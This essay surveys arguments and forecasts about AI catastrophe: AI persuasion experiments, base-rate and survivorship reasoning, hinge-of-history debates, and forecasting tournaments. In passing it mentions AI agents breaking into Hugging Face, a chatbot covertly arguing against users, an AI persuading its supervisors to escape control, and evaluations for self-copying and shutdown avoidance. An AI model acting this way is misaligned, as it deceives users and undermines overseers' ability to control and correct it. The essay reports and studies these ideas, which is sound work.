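AI is now clearly better than humans at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the topics, paid them to prepare for about eight hours and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

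The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the same AI and saw what it would have said at each point in their old conversations, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. It beat professional canvassers, most of whom had held thousands of such conversations, by 5.9 points.

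Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write at human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims strongly predicted persuasion for both humans and AI, whether or not the claims were true.

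This result can be used to argue for or against a human limit. World-class debaters were as persuasive per message as the machine, as one would expect if they were near the limit of how persuasive 54 words can be. But persuasion doesn't have to happen 54 words at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor thought speed was irrelevant in most areas outside games, but here speed and volume accounted for the machine's entire advantage.

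None of this quite tests their prediction that concerned getting people to act against their own interests, because someone who changes her mind about a policy loses nothing by it. Hackenburg and colleagues included a test with real money, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised them by 7 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected a similar test, with a £20 stake, because people often give to charity voluntarily. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour, but the same objection applies to anyone who acts for a cause she has just come to support.

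A fair test would have the persuader try to talk people into a choice they know is worse for them, such as taking the lower of two payments with nothing in return. The stakes would have to be high enough to hurt, which makes the experiment hard to justify ethically. The prediction about persuasion remains untested, though the reason behind it looks weaker than it did in 2025.

### A persuader without an audience

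The effects in these experiments also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects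 are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The chatbot that achieved so little was probably limited more by people's attention than by its skill. It had to wait for users to mention economic policy, while the open conversation was entirely about that subject. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for superhuman persuasion outside experiments and found no evidence of it. He treats this as a warning that success on measurable tasks may not carry over to messier ones, but a shortage of willing listeners would also explain it.

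Which explanation is right matters for the catastrophe claim. Narayanan and Kapoor say that controlling advanced AI will be much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. An AI trying to escape control might need to convince only a few of its supervisors, who have to read what it writes, rather than a bored public.

### Limits outside the machine

Kapoor and Narayanan's more recent position depends less on how good humans are. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor and colleagues also ask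 how to make testing faster.

They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can easily check success and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out their own research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This shows that AI was still worse than good researchers at that kind of work, but not whether good researchers are anywhere near the limit.

Someone could accept all of this newer position and still believe that machines will far surpass human minds, because the limits it relies on for reassurance are in the world around the machine. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot remove these limits by improving its own design. That is convincing for a drug trial, where even a perfect mind would have to wait to see whether the patients recover, but less convincing for harm. The OpenAI agents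 that broke into Hugging Face did not need a regulator's approval or a reorganised workplace. To prevent such harm, Kapoor and colleagues want a wide range of defences rather than relying on slow adoption. Aligning AI with human aims is only one of these defences, and they say that society's resilience is the most neglected and must become central.

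## What a long record of survival and slow change can show

Humanity has survived every danger so far, and society has changed slowly enough for most people alive today to get used to it. Many sceptics about AI catastrophe rely on these facts, including forecasters who expect change to stay slow. According to the debunking argument, growing up in such a world makes catastrophe feel absurd whether or not one is coming. But these facts are also evidence, and we can roughly estimate how much they support the sceptics' view.

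### One distant possibility among many

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) wrote that virtually all Americans alive today have lived in a bubble "outside of history", because their country dominated much of the world and no truly radical technology arrived. He expected AI to burst the bubble but was still not very worried. He called an existential catastrophe a "distant possibility", like every other future anyone might imagine. Nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea where they would lead. Cowen concluded that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely.

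Scott Alexander answered Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People couldn't predict what it would do, but they wouldn't find that reassuring. He estimated a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction.

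Alexander had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried several. In one, extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a probability of 1%. The aliens might instead want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or settle on Venus, and anyone can imagine more outcomes until the probability of "they kill everyone" falls below 1%. But these outcomes are not equally likely or equally specific, so the result depends on how finely the list's author divides the harmless ones.

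Cowen has a stronger point when he objects to arguments for doom with nine parts. If each of nine steps has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all nine are right is only 13%. However, many different chains of events can end in extinction. New restaurants often close, even though each particular cause, such as a rent increase, the chef leaving or a bad review, may be unlikely.

Alexander's rule for total ignorance has a similar weakness. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a 50% chance of being true. But someone equally ignorant about whether AI will bring extinction, great prosperity or neither might give each a one-third chance, so ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability. Alexander's 33% came from thinking about AI, and he wanted Cowen to present a specific case too.

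He also asked what probability Cowen meant by "distant", much as Rabi had asked Fermi about "remote". It could be 33%, the 5–10% that one survey suggests is typical among AI researchers, or 1%. Cowen gave no number, and part of his case doesn't need one. He thought the calm period would end whatever people did about AI, so they might as well get something in return. He also supported research on making AI safe and had paid for some of it. These are reasons to go ahead despite a risk, but they are much stronger if the risk is 1% than if it is 33%.

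### Inventions and successor species

Another version of Cowen's argument uses a base rate. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none of them killed everyone. Alexander replied with a different reference class. About a dozen times, he wrote, a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. Writers on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Alexander's point was that a base rate is useless until someone has argued that AI belongs in the class.

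Even if AI belongs with the inventions, a hundred harmless cases do not make the probability zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a record and nothing else. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, its probability on the next trial is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that every possible rate was equally likely at the start. With no extinctions in 100 inventions, it gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1%. With 12 extinctions among 12 predecessors, it gives 13/14, or about 93%.

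We can check the 1% another way. If each major invention had a 5% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving a hundred of them would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. With a 1% chance each time, it would be 37%. Surviving a hundred inventions is therefore strong evidence against a 5% risk per invention but very weak evidence against a 1% risk. A hundred inventions are too few to support a sceptic's estimate that the chance of AI catastrophe is one in a million.

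The 1% isn't a good estimate for AI either. Laplace's rule would also give a 1% chance that the next major invention turns the sky green, since none has done so yet. People can dismiss that result because they know something about skies and inventions. They also know why the plough could never have killed everyone, so the fact that it didn't is almost no evidence about more dangerous inventions. If only five of the hundred inventions could conceivably have ended humanity, only those five should count, and the rule gives a one-in-seven chance that the next such invention will.

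The class of successor species also has faults. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) say only that our lineage probably drove some other human-like species to extinction, which is much weaker than a claim of a dozen out of a dozen. Also, no earlier species designed its successor or influenced what it wanted. Engineers have some influence over what an AI wants, and whether they have enough is one of the main disagreements between pessimists and sceptics.

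In a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a panic about the destruction of the world or of society. This history is some reason to distrust alarm about new technology in general. But a record of past alarms could not include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to write it down.

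### Surviving for 200,000 years

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues studied a much longer record. They wanted to know how likely humanity is to die out from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes in any given year. Adding up the known hazards would leave out the unknown ones, so they started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk *μ* is constant, the probability of surviving for *t* years is

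e^(−*μt*)

The risk cannot have been high, because humans would then almost certainly have died out already.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 14,500 | About one in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | About one in 485 million |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives, has lasted about two million years, and using that longer record lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000.

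A species' long survival may not show that its past was safe, because only a species that has survived can look back and count the years. Its record won't include its own extinction, however dangerous its past was. Similarly, someone who interviews only veterans of fifty battles won't meet anyone who died in the first, and shouldn't conclude that battles are safe.

How serious this is depends on how long a species takes to become able to date its own fossils. Suppose it always takes exactly 195,000 years. Then every species that can date its fossils has survived at least that long, so only the last 5,000 of our 200,000 years would count as evidence. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000, we would still have a 61% chance of surviving those 5,000 years, so the record could hardly rule out a risk that high.

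But suppose a species becomes scientific at a time set by chance. In a very dangerous world, most species that become scientific before dying out will do so early. For example, if extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science would typically take a million, the few species that succeed will take about 1,000 years on average. Their histories would be short, so our long one is still evidence that the natural risk is low. In the simplest model of this kind, correcting for survivorship weakens the bound of 1 in 87,000 only to about 1 in 53,000, even if science was extremely unlikely to arise.

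The correction is large only if science had almost no chance of arising early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt this because human development does not seem to have followed a strict timetable. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

They also checked their result against events that have little to do with whether scientists exist today. The highest extinction risk they cite for a typical mammal species is about 1 in 560,000 per year. Mass extinctions, including the smaller ones, have happened only about once every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions happen at a rate above the bound, about once every 17,000 years by one estimate, but people in South Africa thrived both before and after the worst eruption of the last two million years.

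### What happens when the cause is new

This reasoning applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 of humanity's 200,000 years, so the other 199,920 provide no evidence about how dangerous they are. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, even the lower of Kennedy's figures puts the risk of extinction that year at about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious bound for natural causes.

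Other animals have already faced a new danger after a long record of survival. According to *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, biologists would expect nine extinctions among 29,400 vertebrate species in 150 years at the background rate of the last two million years. About 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900, mostly because of people. An estimate of the dodo's extinction risk based on its past survival would have been low, and it would have been correct until sailors landed.

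The long record of human survival is some evidence that humans are hard to wipe out. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across the wide range of environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. That should lower anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction from a new disease or a nuclear winter. It is less reassuring about an AI that was trying to kill everyone, because the AI, unlike an asteroid, could search for survivors.

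### Two unusual centuries

Some people doubt AI catastrophe because they think the world doesn't change that fast. In his 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky tried to turn this doubt into a numerical argument. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, which funded research on AI risk. His own first reaction to forecasts of world-changing AI this century was that they were wild and needed very good arguments.

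Karnofsky suggests that when a claim seems too wild, some simple comparison usually makes it look unlikely. For example, when a founder says her startup will be the next Google, listeners can think of the many startups that weren't. The comparison gives them a starting probability, and she can then try to explain why her company is different. If Karnofsky is right, a sense of absurdity sometimes reflects a rough base rate, which people can examine once they identify the comparison.

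Economic growth is one such comparison for AI. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while Karnofsky thinks AI that automated scientific research might make it grow by 100% a year or more. But growth was much slower before those two centuries, and over the whole of history it has mostly accelerated. The economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined, so the period that feels normal to people today is very unusual.

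Economic growth could speed up, but it will have to slow down eventually. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020) calculates in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that if the economy grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce ten billion billion times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.

When researchers at Open Philanthropy extended the long acceleration into the future, they got explosive growth somewhere between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky doesn't put much weight on this projection, and there is good precedent for his caution. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes a 1960 model of world population that fitted a curve in which growth speeds up as the population gets larger. It predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. There are now about eight billion, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that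 the number would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The history of growth is a good reason to doubt that change must stay slow, but it doesn't reliably show when growth would become explosive.

Another common reason for doubt is that people have been trying to build human-level AI for decades and have always failed. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked how much someone who knew almost nothing else about AI should conclude from that. He adapted the mathematics of the sunrise problem, which is to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow given only that it has risen every day so far. In his version, failures to build human-level AI take the place of sunrises.

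If we date the effort from 1956, it had failed for 65 years by 2021. Laplace's rule, applied year by year, would then give a 19% chance of success by 2036 and 54% by 2100. Davidson's methods gave lower figures, 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for the later date. The start date affects the result less than one might expect, because even if people have in some sense been trying for 10,000 years, the coming decades will contain a large share of all the research and computing power ever put into it.

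Karnofsky's own estimates were higher, at about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He argued that the gap was small enough for ordinary evidence about AI to close. Five years later there is far more of that evidence, so a forecast that deliberately ignores it matters much less. The forecast also covered only when AI would arrive and gave no probability that AI would do harm.

### The odds of living at the most important time

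MacAskill makes the pessimists' position look far less likely by comparing people alive now with everyone else, past and future. If AI is about to decide the whole future of civilisation, people alive now are among the most influential ever. He measures influence by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them for later. He assumes that before looking at any evidence, people should think of themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live.

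If humanity spreads to other stars, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. The chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential would be one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would be one in 100 million. Raising even that chance to one in ten would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten million. MacAskill estimates that a clinical trial whose result is barely statistically significant has a likelihood ratio of about three. He doesn't see how informal arguments about AI could be millions of times stronger.

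MacAskill also finds the conclusion "fishy". If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Likewise, when people conclude that they live at the most important moment in history, they have most likely made a mistake in their reasoning. Suppose the true chance is one in 100 million, and only one person in a hundred would reach this conclusion by mistake. The people who were mistaken would still outnumber those who were right by about a million to one. MacAskill mentions Li Si, who told the ruler of Qin more than 2,000 years ago, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages," and urged him to conquer the rest of China.

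The most important reply is Andreas Mogensen's *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). MacAskill's calculation assumes that humanity survives and has a vast number of descendants. If AI kills everyone this century, those descendants will never exist. The tiny probability it produces therefore doesn't count against a forecast of extinction.

Mogensen makes the same point with mathematics. Let *N* be the number of people still to come, in millions, including those alive now. If *N* is uncertain, the starting probability of being among the million most influential of them is the average of 1/*N*, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average of *N*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people in his example are the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion.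 The probability stays far above MacAskill's even if the risk of extinction is much lower. A 1 in 10,000 chance still contributes about 1 in 77 million.

MacAskill's second argument is based on the trend so far. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing of most threats to humanity and held moral views that would horrify people today. MacAskill argues that influence has grown since then because knowledge has, so he expects future people to have more influence than we do. Mogensen replies that this argument makes us the most influential people so far, which should also be very improbable for a random draw. He adds that people in 1600 helped determine what later people would know and want. They count as less influential only if MacAskill classes such effects as investment, and Mogensen thinks MacAskill never clearly defines what counts as investment.

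MacAskill concedes that fast technological progress is the best reason to believe the present is unusually important, since a civilisation that invents things quickly is more likely to come across the decisive ones. He also accepts that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but he doubts that they are alive now. He cares because he wants to know whether to give money away today or save it for them.

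Karnofsky's starting point is between the two extremes. If there is a 10% chance that humanity founds a lasting galactic civilisation within the next 100 centuries, then each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which it happens. He gave this century a 15–30% chance of being the most important. Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to that range takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of between about 180 and 430. Arguments about a future technology would have to be strong to provide this, but the ratio is far smaller than ten million.

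### Who has to supply the evidence

Cowen argued in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that people who think AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case. Thorstad makes a detailed version of this demand about the singularity hypothesis, the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than any human. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI's intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and grows a thousandfold within eighteen. Thorstad says such claims are extraordinary and require extraordinary evidence.

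Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low starting probability. The demand for extraordinary evidence then follows from probability theory, so his argument depends on why the starting probability is low. He gives several reasons. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Factories take time to build, and transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms.

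Computer chips are one of his main examples. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research as at the beginning. This is a real obstacle, but the same figures can also support the other side. Chips improved about three-million-fold over those 43 years. If computers had been doing the research, and their research ability had grown even a thousandth as much as the chips improved, it would have grown about 3,000-fold, far more than the eighteen-fold increase needed.

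Thorstad doubts that ability grows anything like that fast. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains. He may be right, but machines can far surpass people through steady gains without an explosion, as they did in chess.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use this kind of gap in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), a defence of the singularity hypothesis. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety but faces much less convincing objections. They also defend the strong version with evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur.

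Thorstad says that pessimists who no longer claim there will be an intelligence explosion have more to prove. If AI improves gradually, people have longer to react, and rival systems have time to catch up with the leader. Pessimists also have to explain how an AI without godlike powers could destroy humanity. Carlsmith's 2021 report relies on more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money, influencing people and getting control of weapons. Thorstad replies that Carlsmith has not shown in enough detail how these could cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one. AI agents have since hacked the company Hugging Face, but that is a long way from killing eight billion people or permanently taking power from them.

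## Two studies of forecasters who doubt AI catastrophe

The typical superforecaster thinks AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. This opinion deserves attention because superforecasters have given sensible probabilities on many short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies that compare their forecasts about AI with those of people who are more worried. If the debunking argument explains their doubts, they should have underestimated how fast AI would improve and should find it hard to believe that machines will outdo people. They did underestimate AI's progress, but the sceptics in the later study expected machines to outdo people at most mental work this century.

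### A tournament on human extinction

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They estimated the danger from each hazard, answered dozens of shorter-term questions and could earn money by persuading others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree, but the groups still disagreed at the end.

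The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 from any cause a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The gap in percentage points was widest on AI, with AI experts giving a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 and superforecasters giving 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

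People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. Someone who doubts AI catastrophe only because thinking machines seem absurd has no reason to be unusually calm about nuclear war. A forecaster who is calm about every hazard is probably relying on something more general, such as humanity's record of survival. The gaps between experts and superforecasters fit this explanation, because they were similar for nuclear war and AI. Experts gave extinction through nuclear war a 0.55% chance, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and the AI experts' estimate for AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

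Such small probabilities may also depend on how the question is worded. One reader of the announcement noticed that when the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds ("one in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute guessed in reply that superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, were less affected. But even a much weaker effect could make the 0.38% estimate far lower.

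The experts were unusual too. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Half of the experts also dropped out before the end. The gap between the groups therefore partly reflects who signed up and who stayed.

### Four surprises about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

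| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters had expected AI to first reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030. AI reached that level in July 2025, well before its more famous results in mathematics.

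Multiplying the four probabilities in each column makes this set of results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But this calculation treats the four results as independent, and they probably had a common cause, since language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected. If so, they count as roughly one surprise, and the experts' advantage is closer to a factor of three.

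The experts also underestimated AI, and as a group they were more worried about it. The tournament's most and least worried forecasters largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* likewise found much more agreement about AI's near future than about its dangers, although AI experts expected some abilities to arrive somewhat sooner. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is far-fetched could therefore make much the same short-range forecasts as someone who fears it.

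Forecasters don't always underestimate AI either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for several benchmarks in 2025 were close to the results. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had pointed to the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in its scores. Others had expected AI companies not to disclose high scores. Only the first of these mistakes resembles the absurdity heuristic, and we would still need to know whether those forecasters had thought a high score was absurd or just difficult.

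### A rule that predicts no change

By contrast, the tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

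On all these questions the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two rules. One predicts no change, so its forecast for the price of hydrogen, for example, is the latest known price. The other extends the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

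This is the best evidence in the tournament for the sceptics' view that the world changes slowly. A person who knew nothing about the subjects could have matched the experts by assuming that everything would stay as it was. However, this rule does well on average because many things stay the same, and it is always wrong about anything that changes. No AI had won olympiad gold by 2022, so someone using the rule would have predicted that none would by 2025. They would also have predicted human survival, however dangerous AI was, because humanity had not gone extinct by 2022.

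The trend rule did at least as well and gives sceptics less support. AI's scores were already rising in 2022, so the rule predicted they would keep rising. A sceptic who appeals to simple rules therefore needs a reason to apply the no-change rule to AI instead.

Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on existential risk, so neither superforecasters, who gave low estimates of the danger, nor worried experts can cite their overall accuracy in the tournament as a reason to trust their estimates. Because only a few of the questions concerned AI, the result doesn't show whether the people who foresaw its progress were more worried than the rest.

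Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. Forecasters learn very slowly whether they were right, and it is hard to find short-range questions that can substitute for long-range ones. Most of the evidence that superforecasters forecast well comes from questions about the next two years.

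One result slightly favours the sceptics. The participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. The institute is testing whether people with this skill also forecast the distant future more accurately, but people can be good at predicting a consensus that turns out to be wrong.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

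### Eight weeks of argument

Scott Alexander suggested that the tournament had failed to change minds because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that gave the arguments a better chance of changing minds.

In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics and 11 pessimists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The pessimists were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of these pessimists.

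The sceptics prepared by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century, and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median pessimist spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median pessimist put it at 25%. After eight weeks, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of even this small change came from the discussions. Three of the six pessimists who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians were starting to take notice.

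Both sides could describe each other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. The sceptics had reasons for their forecasts, and people can hear a good case and still find it weak, so their refusal to change their minds does not necessarily mean that a feeling was stopping them.

Those reasons support very different probabilities. One sceptic put the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a billion, an estimate that would need a very strong argument about AI in particular. The median sceptic's estimate of one in a thousand is much easier to defend.

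### The question that would help most

The participants and organisers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's forecasts. They thought of about 250 and collected forecasts on the most promising. The best one for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

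Rosenberg and colleagues show how much this would help with a typical pair, whom they call Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (a pessimist).

| | Blake | Yael | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find all three abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, as of 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

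A finding that AI had these abilities would push the two further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would move closer if evaluators found nothing, because that would reassure Yael. Combining their views gives a 22% chance of a positive finding, so the expected difference is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

Rosenberg and colleagues instead measure disagreement with a formula from information theory. They report a 5.35% reduction, which they express as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48. By either method, the best question they found would remove only about one point of disagreement.

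The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the three abilities. Sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of danger would affect them. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was one kind of demonstration, although breaking into a company doesn't show that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

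Participants also considered a future in which AI has killed large numbers of people in one event, and then more people in another, by 2030. The median sceptic said this would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 1.3%, which would leave most of the gap in place.

The two sides also trusted different people. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the danger, the median pessimist's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same. Sceptics would learn most if other superforecasters became worried. People whose judgement one trusts may have changed their minds for a good reason, so following them needn't be conformity.

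### What the sceptics already believed about machines

The most important result for the debunking argument came from a survey about AI's longer-term future. Respondents answered questions about "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

| Forecast | Median sceptic | Median pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
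| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics were as confident as the pessimists that machines would outperform people at most mental work this century, so a pessimist who tells them they have met only human minds is explaining away a doubt they mostly don't have. They doubt that change will be fast and that it will end in extinction, so the premise about history is the one that could affect them.

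The premise about intelligence may still matter a little. The survey's definition of powerful AI did not require superintelligence. The sceptics expected AI to take longer to surpass people in every relevant field, and Rosenberg and colleagues left forecasts of superintelligence for later research. Some sceptics also argued that killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI. Someone who has only dealt with humans might overestimate that difficulty.

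The sceptics had several explanations for the long gap between powerful AI and 2450. AI might keep failing at a few important tasks, as self-driving cars have, and robots might lag behind software. AI might also run out of useful data to learn from. Or people might develop powerful AI but decide not to use it widely. The median sceptic gave this last possibility a 20% chance, and the median pessimist gave it 4%. Three of the 11 sceptics thought AI would never replace humans as the main force shaping the future.

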